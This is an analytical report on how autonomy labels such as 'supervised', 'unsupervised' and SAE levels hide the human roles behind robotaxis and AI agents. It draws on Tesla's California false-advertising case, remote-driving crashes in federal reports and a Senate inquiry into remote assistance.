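# Autonomy labels and the human role behind them: supervision, remote staff and disclosure

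## What autonomy labels say and what they leave out

An autonomy label is a word or level that indicates to outsiders how far a machine works without people. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use labels such as "supervised", "driverless" and "Level 4". Makers of delivery robots may write "remotely monitored", and vendors of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) promise "human approval". Passengers rely on these labels when they decide whether to watch the road. Lawmakers also base legal definitions on them. California's vehicle code defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets Level 3, 4 or 5 of an engineering standard, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's analysis of a bill on the staff behind robotaxis.

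Few systems labelled autonomous work entirely alone, and two with the same label can depend on people to very different degrees. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may have staff in an operations centre who answer its requests, a crew who drive out when it gets stuck, and sometimes a person who can steer it remotely. A software agent may pause until its user approves a payment.

### The people behind the machine

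| Role | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In the driver's seat | Steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the road, alone or with a system that does part of this |
| Safety monitor | In the vehicle, as a company employee | Watches the vehicle and can stop it or take over |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | Gives the machine information, advice or a new goal, but does not steer |
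| Remote monitor | Elsewhere | Watches one or more machines, with or without the power to act |
| Approver | Usually at a screen | Allows or refuses an action that an agent proposes, before the agent takes it |
| Reviewer | Usually at a screen | Checks an automated decision, such as a refused loan, before or after it takes effect |
| Field technician | Travels to the machine | Frees, moves or repairs it, and deals with police and firefighters on the spot |

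One person may hold several of these roles in a single shift, and a remote assistant with the right equipment can become a remote driver within seconds. *Automated Driving Roles*, Newly Possible's comparison of terms across national rules, notes that "operator" can mean a human or an organisation. This report therefore uses the word only in quotations, in other writers' terms, and in "operator ratio", where it means people.

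The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, sorts the work differently, into operators, supervisors, deciders, responders, standby staff and maintainers, each either on site or remote. His distinction between supervisors and deciders is especially useful for reading labels. A supervisor has to notice trouble and step in even when the machine sends no request, while a decider waits for a request and answers it. If the machine fails to detect a hazard, a supervisor may still catch it, but a decider may never hear of it.

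### From undersea vehicles to driving levels

Graded scales of automation go back to work on remotely controlled submersibles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles, their arms and their sensors, and set out a ten-level scale. In the scale's best-known wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the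 person.

A single autonomy level is a poor description of a machine that is highly automatic in one respect and manual in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own position between manual and automatic. A delivery robot might find an obstacle by itself, hand the choice of route to a person, and then drive the chosen route by itself. Scales for software agents have since appeared, including the five-level one that Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. At its fourth level, the user is an "approver".

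The dominant scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. It rests on two ideas, the dynamic driving task and the fallback. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is the response when something fails or when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions its designers planned for, such as certain streets in dry weather. It may end with a person driving on or with a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside.

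Levels 0 and 1 leave most of the driving to a person, and Level 5 would work wherever an ordinary human driver could. The labels in dispute today nearly all sit between them:

- **Level 2:** The system steers and controls speed. The driver watches the road, responds to whatever the system misses, and is the fallback.
- **Level 3:** The system performs the whole dynamic driving task, so the person may look away, but that person must take over when the system requests it.
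- **Level 4:** The system performs the whole task and the fallback as well, within its planned conditions. Anyone on board is a passenger.

Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing that the car can reach a safe stop without human help. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when a shoulder is free, but it remains at Level 3 because it may need its human if it fails on a bridge with no shoulder. The standard has no intermediate levels. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind it, said in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that "Level 2-Plus", a term popular with marketing departments, does not exist.

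SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a vehicle's level, so under its standard the manufacturer assigns one according to what it designed the feature to do, and nobody certifies it by testing. The level describes the intended division of labour between the human and the system, which may differ from what happens on a given drive. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel with orders to supervise it, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts under the standard as the person ready to take over.

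Remote staff make it harder to assign a level. Wendling's example is a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. She classes the vehicle as Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it around with a joystick, which is remote driving, and as Level 4 if that person only sends an instruction and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre by itself, which is remote assistance. The standard is somewhat looser. It describes a delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself safely, and is still Level 4 when a remote driver takes it back to its yard. The level depends on whether the design needs a person to perform the fallback.

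The definition of remote assistance also has a weakness. SAE International says the automated system performs the whole driving task even while a remote assistant helps it. In one of its examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. Yet the standard counts recognising and classifying objects, which the assistant has just done, as part of the driving task. Koopman argues that a person who decides whether a traffic light is red has likewise done part of the driving, and owes other road users the same care as a driver. His objection seems right as a description of the work, but it does not make the assistant a driver in every legal sense, and Koopman himself thinks "driver or assistant" is the wrong question.

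He also writes that an SAE level "has very little to do with how human operators are involved". That is slightly overstated, since the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether a person is the fallback. But he is right that the level doesn't indicate how many operators there are or how often they help. A Level 4 vehicle could request help once a month or once every mile, from a staff of five or five hundred, and its level would be the same.

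### "Supervised", "unsupervised", "remotely monitored"

Everyday labels are vaguer than the levels. To understand what one means, a reader needs to know who is watching, where they are, whether they watch continuously or only on request, and what power they have to act.

**"Supervised"** has a narrow meaning in the SAE standard. The supervisor is the driver of a Level 1 or 2 vehicle, who watches the system, corrects it and does the rest of the driving. That is roughly the sense in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", where the customer is the supervisor. In ordinary English the word stretches much further. The supervisor might be:

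- an employee in the passenger seat with a stop button and no steering wheel
- an employee in another city who watches one video feed all day
- a manager who looks in when an alarm sounds

Only the first two watch continuously, and any of the three may be unable to steer. Koopman adds in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the distinction between supervised and driverless automation, which is dangerous if drivers stop paying attention as a result.

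"Unsupervised" can mean that the customer need not watch the road, that no employee is in the vehicle, that nobody anywhere watches continuously, or that nobody helps at all. Each claim is stronger than the one before. A company may use the word when only the first is true, while a passenger will probably assume something close to the last. SAE International also advises against the older terms "unmanned," "autonomous" and "self-driving." It objects to "unmanned" because the term does not distinguish an empty vehicle that drives itself from one that a person drives remotely.

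**"Remotely monitored"** means that the monitoring happens away from the vehicle, but not necessarily that a person does it. In the standard, monitoring covers sensing by people or machines, whether of the road, the vehicle's condition, the automated system or the user. The term therefore applies both to a server that logs brake temperatures and to a person watching a live view of the street.

The monitor's powers can change what the job is called. SAE International gives the example of a person who stands outside a car while it parks itself, holding down a button on the key fob and releasing it if a dog gets in the way. It classes that person as a remote driver because watching and responding are part of driving. Under the California bill, a person who can alert a vehicle to the need for a minimal risk condition, without driving it, provides remote assistance. An employee who watches a video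 feed and can order a stop could plausibly fit either description.

Designers of uncrewed boats addressed the same confusion by using two scales. The *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, a US marine-technology partnership, proposes five levels of autonomy and, separately, three levels of supervision: attended, monitored and independent. "Attended" means that watchkeepers supervise the vessel continuously and stand ready to act. Operators can then choose closer supervision in a crowded harbour than in open water without changing the boat's autonomy level.

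### Three fleets with one label

Suppose three companies each run 100 robotaxis. No employee rides along and no passenger has to watch the road, so all three truthfully call their service "unsupervised". Fleet A has 2 remote staff on duty, Fleet B has 20 and Fleet C has 100. Each vehicle requests help once an hour and each request takes one person a minute to handle, so every fleet has 100 minutes of work an hour. Then a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and all 100 vehicles in each fleet stop and request help at once.

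| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Staff to vehicles | 1 to 50 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 1 |
| Share of staff time that routine requests fill | 83% | 8% | under 2% |
| Longest wait for a person in the power cut | 49 minutes | 4 minutes | none |

For each fleet, the label means that nobody on board is responsible for watching and that the passenger may read a book. It doesn't show whether anyone is watching from outside the vehicle, whether that person can steer, how often the vehicles need help or how long they wait for it.

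Routine requests keep Fleet C's staff busy for about one minute an hour, and the staffing figures don't show what they do with the other 59. Each may be watching a single vehicle, ready to stop it, in which case the service is supervised remotely and "unsupervised" describes only the cabin. They may be remote drivers waiting to take over, which would make the vehicles Level 3. Or the company may just be cautious in its first month. Fleet A's headcount is equally ambiguous, because its vehicles may be the most capable of the three or its staff may be the most overstretched. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle would not separate the fleets either, since it covers Levels 3, 4 and 5.

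### Four quantities

Four facts would tell the fleets apart.

**Role** is what the people are allowed to do and what they must do without being asked. It comes first because the other three mean little without it. Twenty remote drivers, for example, are a different workforce from twenty remote assistants.

**Operator ratio** is the number of people on duty compared with the number of machines in service at the same moment. Payroll figures are a poor substitute because they include people who are off duty. Keeping 20 posts filled around the clock takes about 84 employees on 40-hour weeks, so Fleet B could advertise nearly one employee per vehicle while its operator ratio was one to five.

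**Intervention rate** is the number of interventions divided by a stated amount of work. An intervention is any act by a person that changes, approves or replaces what the machine does during a task. For a robotaxi that averages 12 miles and three trips an hour, one intervention an hour is the same rate as one every 12 miles or one every three trips, though one every three trips sounds much worse than one an hour.

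**Response time** runs from the moment a machine needs a person to the moment that person's act takes effect. For a remote assistant, it starts with the vehicle's request. For a monitor whose duty is to catch what the machine misses, it starts when the hazard appears, whether or not the vehicle has detected anything. The time scale also varies with the role. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, which gives the human that long to respond. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, the California bill as it stood in July 2026 would let city attorneys and county counsels sue over a commercial autonomous vehicle that caused an obstruction for more than 30 minutes during an emergency.

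## "Supervised" and "unsupervised" in Tesla's cars and robotaxis

Tesla, the US electric-car maker, includes "supervised" in the name of the driving software it offers to car owners and uses "unsupervised" to describe its robotaxis that carry passengers with no employee on board. Over twelve years, the company's labels have changed far more often than the duties of the people behind them.

| Label | What it covers | Who on board must watch the road |
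|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot", from 2014 | Driver assistance in customers' cars | The driver |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability", from 2016 | More extensive driver assistance | The driver |
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the later name | The same product line | The driver |
| Robotaxi with a safety monitor, from June 2025 | A ride service | A Tesla employee |
| "Unsupervised" robotaxi, from January 2026 | The same service | Nobody |

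### What the owner of a "(Supervised)" car must do

The first three names all refer to Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. That duty stays the same even after the car has handled every turn of the owner's commute for a month.

Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that in October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the middle of 2027. Dow adds that for a decade the usual promised date had been the end of the following year. Until Tesla delivers this, no privately owned Tesla is "unsupervised".

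### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's marketing in May 2021. In its formal complaint about the dealer licence, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), it objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two passages on Tesla's website. One described a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the other, buyers need only get in and name a destination, and the car would park itself after they got out. The DMV argued that the names and passages together presented the cars as autonomous vehicles, which they were not. It cited California's bans on misleading vehicle advertising and on claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks.

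Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV quoted it against the company, arguing that a disclaimer that contradicts the headline claim is itself misleading and cannot cure the violation.

The DMV amended its complaint in November 2023, and in June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). A five-day hearing followed in July 2025. The judge proposed a decision that November, and the DMV adopted her findings on 16 December, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

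Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge as finding that the name "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", but that it followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead. She found that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The Daily Dot reproduced a passage in which she wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving" could travel safely without a human driver's "constant, undivided attention". Tesla had argued that the "no action required" sentence described a future aim, but the judge pointed out that it was in the present tense. She refused to order restitution because the case had not established any measurable financial loss.

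The penalty was mild given the findings. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each, but the DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. According to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*, Tesla could avoid the dealer suspension by stating within 60 days either that it had stopped using "Autopilot" for systems below Level 3, or that it had changed the cars so that "Autopilot" reached Level 3 or above. The DMV delayed the dealer suspension for 90 days, which is why some news reports gave Tesla 60 days and others 90.

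Tesla took the first option. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that the company ended Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026. Tesla also moved Full Self-Driving from an $8,000 purchase to a $99-a-month subscription. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would suspend neither licence.

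Oddly, the order required Tesla to give up the name "Autopilot", which the judge had found ambiguous, but not "Full Self-Driving", which she had found false. The DMV's explanation is that Tesla had already dealt with the second name by adding "(Supervised)" some time after the November 2023 complaint. The judge seems to have been less satisfied than the DMV with this change. She noted it and remarked that it would be no burden for Tesla to make its marketing clearer still.

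### Tesla's defence, and how well it holds up

After complying with the DMV's order, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate it in a complaint dated 13 February 2026. Tesla says the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla can already sell cars in the state, so the suit is mostly about the finding of false advertising, which could help people who sue the company over crashes or refunds.

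According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that its marketing and manuals repeatedly tell people the systems are not autonomous, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing those warnings. This is a fair answer to the charge that Tesla hid the driver's duty from its customers, but a weaker answer to a charge about advertising. A buyer who reads both "Full Self-Driving" and "not autonomous" has to decide which one Tesla means. People also see the name long before they reach the order page, and some, such as a passenger or a relative who borrows the car, will never see that page.

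Tesla also says that the DMV never proved any real confusion. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), it said that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". But a driver who wrongly believes that the car needs no watching has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and several customers had sued Tesla in other courts. The judge also had survey evidence. Electrek reports that a poll presented by Tesla's own expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names about what the systems could do. Electrek's coverage of the case is openly hostile to Tesla, so its brief summary of the poll should be checked against the poll itself. If the figure is right, it seriously weakens Tesla's argument. Most buyers understood the names, but one in three is a very high rate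 of confusion about whether to watch the road.

Tesla told the administrative court in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had given them "implicit approval" by doing nothing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV's delay may affect whether a penalty is fair, but it has little to do with whether the names mislead anybody.

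Tesla's free-speech defence also depends on whether the names mislead. Its 2023 filing claimed First Amendment protection for speech that is "truthful and nonmisleading", so misleading names would fall outside the protection it claimed. The defence is stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". Tesla has long said that "Autopilot" refers to aircraft systems, which do most of the flying but still need a pilot, and the judge accepted that the word has more than one meaning. If a court overturns part of the ruling, the finding on "Autopilot" seems more likely to fall.

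Tesla added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after 2022, so the word can't excuse the company's advertisements from 2021 and 2022. The addition is a real improvement because it puts the warning in the name instead of further down the page. But the name still includes "Full Self-Driving", which "Supervised" contradicts, and people use "supervised" loosely in ordinary English.

The DMV has said it will defend the judge's findings in court, according to the news digest Briefly, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Tesla has done better in a separate federal case brought by car buyers. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stopped them from suing as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about their cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full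 Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The decision concerned whether buyers could sue together, so it doesn't show that the names are accurate.

### From a monitor on board to an empty car

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. The monitors could override the system with a kill switch, according to TechSpot. Tesla told investors later that year that the Austin fleet had covered about 250,000 miles. Those miles were supervised under the definitions in the previous section, though by an employee rather than the customer.

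Tesla removed the monitors gradually. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed that the company was starting to test cars in Austin with nobody inside, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Tesla began removing monitors from the passenger service on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead's (2026) *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. Seven months later the change was still hard to confirm from outside, and on 20 August Bonk (2026) wrote only that the Austin fleet looked fully autonomous, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

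By early September Tesla was also running cars without monitors in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried monitors. California treats the system as Level 2, which means Tesla lacks the permits for a driverless service. In a bill analysis, *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Transportation complains that the company advertises its vehicles as autonomous while taking advantage of a "Level 2+ loophole".

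Fleet size is harder to establish than the list of cities. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies but does not require them to report how many vehicles they run. The best available count for mid-2026 is about 26 active cars, with roughly 16 in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. It comes from the tracking site Robotaxi Tracker, whose data appear in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

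### What an "unsupervised mile" counts

In late July 2026, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles. At a 3 September event in Austin for its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, it announced that the total had passed one million. Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September.

These figures imply that the driverless fleet was growing fast. Going from 380,000 to one million miles in about six weeks takes about 15,000 miles a day. Twenty-six cars would each have to drive more than 550 miles a day, which is barely possible in city traffic even without stopping to charge. At a more realistic 200 miles a day each, it would take about 75 cars. So either Tesla had added a lot of vehicles since the middle of the year, or it had taken monitors out of cars that the tracking site had missed. New Cybercabs probably account for some of the growth, since a Tesla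 executive said in October that all those built at the Texas factory were going into the company's own fleet.

By James's account, a mile is "unsupervised" if no safety monitor is in the car. In this narrow sense, a mile could qualify even if an employee watched the video feed throughout or followed in a second car, or if the vehicle got stuck and a person in an office drove it out. Waymo, the much larger robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports more than 200 million "rider-only" miles. "Rider-only" is a better name for what both companies count, because it describes who is in the car and makes no claim about who is watching from elsewhere, although Waymo slightly undermines this by putting "fully autonomous" in front of it.

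Mileage is also a poor way to detect dependence on remote staff. Suppose that over one million miles, the cars needed a remote driver once every 100 miles, and that the driver moved the car 100 feet each time. Tesla would have needed 10,000 interventions, but remote staff would have driven only about 190 miles, or 0.02% of the total. The headline mileage would be the same with no interventions. Outsiders would need the number of interventions to tell the difference, and Tesla doesn't publish it. James notes that the company has also released no detailed safety or disengagement data for these operations and no breakdown of the miles by city.

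Tesla has told regulators that its remote staff may drive a vehicle remotely at under 10 mph to reposition it or get it out of a difficult spot, according to Self Driving Cars 360. It is unknown whether Tesla subtracts these remotely driven stretches from its unsupervised miles.

### Remote drivers in the federal crash reports

The clearest evidence of what Tesla's remote staff do comes from crash reports. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Each report includes a narrative, which the company can ask the agency to keep confidential. Tesla did so every time until May 2026, when it released all 17 of its narratives. They were partly favorable to Tesla, since Electrek concluded that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes. But they also revealed that a Tesla employee had been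 driving remotely in two of them, and a third case followed within weeks.

| Date and place | Why remote staff became involved | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The system would not move forward, and the safety monitor requested support | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor requested help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
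| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In the January case, Tesla wrote that "the teleoperator took over vehicle control when the ADS [automated driving system] was stopped". Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal filing, preserves this wording and also lists the system as "verified engaged". That entry may be accurate under the 30-second rule, but anyone who read only the data fields would conclude that the software was driving when the car hit the barricade.

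Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. If so, it is strange that someone drove the car remotely. TechSpot instead describes a monitor with only a kill switch, who could have stopped the car but would have needed a colleague to move it. Either way, the car had two human helpers at once, one on board and one remote, and the miles it drove with a monitor would not have counted as unsupervised.

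The Houston crash is more relevant to the "unsupervised" label because it happened after Tesla began running cars without monitors. In its report of the crash, Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the operator field for the first time. Motorhead has since counted five crashes with a remote driver in control, three of them after 22 January, and says that in four of the five the car had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over. This count is a critic's reading of the filings, but it is consistent with the three cases above.

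None of this makes the cars Level 2, because a vehicle can remain at Level 4 when a person drives it away after it has brought itself to a safe stop, as the previous section explained. Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because companies file these reports only after crashes. The five crashes might come from 50 remote drives or from 50,000, so we can't tell from the reports whether Tesla's remote drivers are bad at their job.

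The reports show that people sometimes drive these cars, and how easily the terms for their role can be confused. In the Houston narrative, Tesla described the car as being "supported remotely" and called the employee a "remote assistance operator", but in the operator field of the same report it identified that employee as the vehicle's driver or operator.

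## How remote staff help a machine

Tesla is unusual in letting its remote staff drive. At most US companies with driverless vehicles, remote staff only give information and advice, and the vehicle does all the steering and braking. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora, likens the job to that of a dispatcher who helps a human trucker deal with an unusual road closure.

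### A session, step by step

The fullest public description of a session is Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which the company expanded in a letter to the US Senate in February 2026. A typical session at Waymo goes like this:

1. The vehicle reaches a scene that its software finds ambiguous, such as roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. It sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without any.
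2. Waymo's system matches the request with a free assistant who holds the certification for that type of question.
3. The assistant watches live video from the exterior cameras alongside a 3D picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind the footage to see how the scene developed.
4. The assistant answers. In the simplest cases this means confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases the assistant tells the vehicle to use a particular lane, and in the hardest proposes a path around the obstacle.
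5. The driving system checks the answer against what its sensors now show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next request, probably from another vehicle. If the car is still stuck, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

Waymo says its remote assistants answer a vehicle's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The vehicle keeps working on the problem while it waits, and the company says vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers.

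Other companies divide the work slightly differently. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, the vehicle typically stops and sends its plan with the question, and the assistant approves the plan or suggests another path. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, assistants approve moves that may fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, which is closer to giving permission than to supplying a missing fact. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its "TeleGuidance tacticians" sound as well as pictures and shows them the vehicle's next planned move.

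### How remote driving and monitoring differ

Tesla's procedure starts in the same way, with a request from the car or a rider. According to Tesla's letter to the Senate, its remote staff can then give advice, change the route, reboot a system, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can take direct control. The car must be stationary when this begins, and its software must grant access and limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla allows direct control so that an employee can drive the car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew or the police.

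The speed cap limits the damage a remote driver can do but doesn't prevent mistakes. The three remote-driving crashes that Electrek described all happened below the cap.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If one of its cars stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The employee decides when the car moves, but Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving. The company told the Senate in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

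Passive monitoring differs from both because the person watches without waiting for a request. Waymo firmly says its assistants don't do this. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Tesla's remote staff likewise watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to cars at will. Zoox wrote that its tacticians monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help. Nuro, which develops self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles, referred to assistants who "supervise" vehicles.

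With Koopman's "deciders", there is no monitor to watch for hazards that the car misses. But nobody has to stare at uneventful video for hours, which people do badly.

### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In his letter to Waymo, Markey (2026) complained that the industry had published little about its remote staff. He asked each company 14 questions about how often staff intervene, where they work, their qualifications, how fast the connection is and how the company keeps them sober and awake. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed under Markey's questioning that some of the company's remote assistants work overseas.

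The results appeared on 31 March in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The central finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Their reasons varied:

- Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well the system drives, since most requests need no answer.
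- May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly, and that companies count sessions in different ways, so the numbers "could be misleading".
- Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and offered a confidential briefing.
- Tesla skipped the question, along with those on delay, on crashes involving remote staff and on internal policies. It cited trade secrets at the end of its letter.
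- Motional and Zoox described their procedures and gave no rate.

May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable and supports adopting a common definition, but a company could still publish its own figure with an explanation. Waymo's second argument is weaker. Markey had asked for both the number of sessions and the proportion in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, and that proportion would have supplied the correction Waymo said the raw number needed. Waymo keeps detailed metrics by city and time of day, so it could presumably have answered. The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because a rival could learn a lot from Waymo's rate and no company wants to be the only one to publish.

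Motional came closest to giving a number. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. This suggests progress with obstacles, but the total number of sessions could have risen or fallen.

The companies said almost as little about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. Motional wrote that it had had no such crashes or near misses. Aurora responded by repeating that its staff only give advice. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to the federal crash reports, and Waymo again claimed confidentiality.

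Several replies also disputed the senator's vocabulary. Motional wrote that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators" but uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance", whose agents approve plans and suggest paths. Motional objects to the word "operator" because it implies that someone is operating the vehicle remotely. Anyone who read only the first half of that answer would conclude that Motional has no remote staff.

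### Location and licences

Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants outside the United States. It has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and about 70 assistants are on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Those assistants must hold a Philippine driving licence, pass an English test and have a clean driving record, and Waymo trains them on local road rules. Only the US-based Event Response Team handles the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

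The other companies require a US licence, though Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a vehicle on US roads should have passed a US driving test. That seems a reasonable minimum for someone who interprets American signs and signals, but it is harder to justify for the simplest tasks on Waymo's list, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Waymo certifies staff by task, which is a sensible way to address part of the problem, but outsiders can't see which tasks it sends to which country.

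Markey also objects that overseas centres may fall under foreign law instead of US data-protection rules. Waymo replies that it encrypts the connection, limits each account to the functions its holder is certified to use, and can shift work between centres if one fails. In his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would also introduce legislation on remote assistants' location, qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

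### How much the delay matters

One-way delay, or latency, is the time a piece of information takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. It doesn't include the time the person needs to look at the scene and answer. The companies gave these figures in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's staff:

| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
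| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona and Michigan | 150 (median) |
| Waymo | Philippines | 250 (median) |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

These delays add up for a remote driver, who sees the road late and whose commands then take time to reach the car. With 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 25 mph travels about 18 feet before it can respond to something the camera has just picked up, even if the driver reacts instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels about 7 feet. Markey's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, so Tesla's failure to give a figure is a serious omission, as it is the one company that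 allows remote driving.

Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving does. Waymo's Philippine centres add about a fifth of a second to an exchange that lasts several seconds, most of which the person spends looking and thinking. The report says that no study or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for assistance, yet it treats the range of delay figures as a serious risk in itself. That seems overstated when the vehicle avoids collisions by itself.

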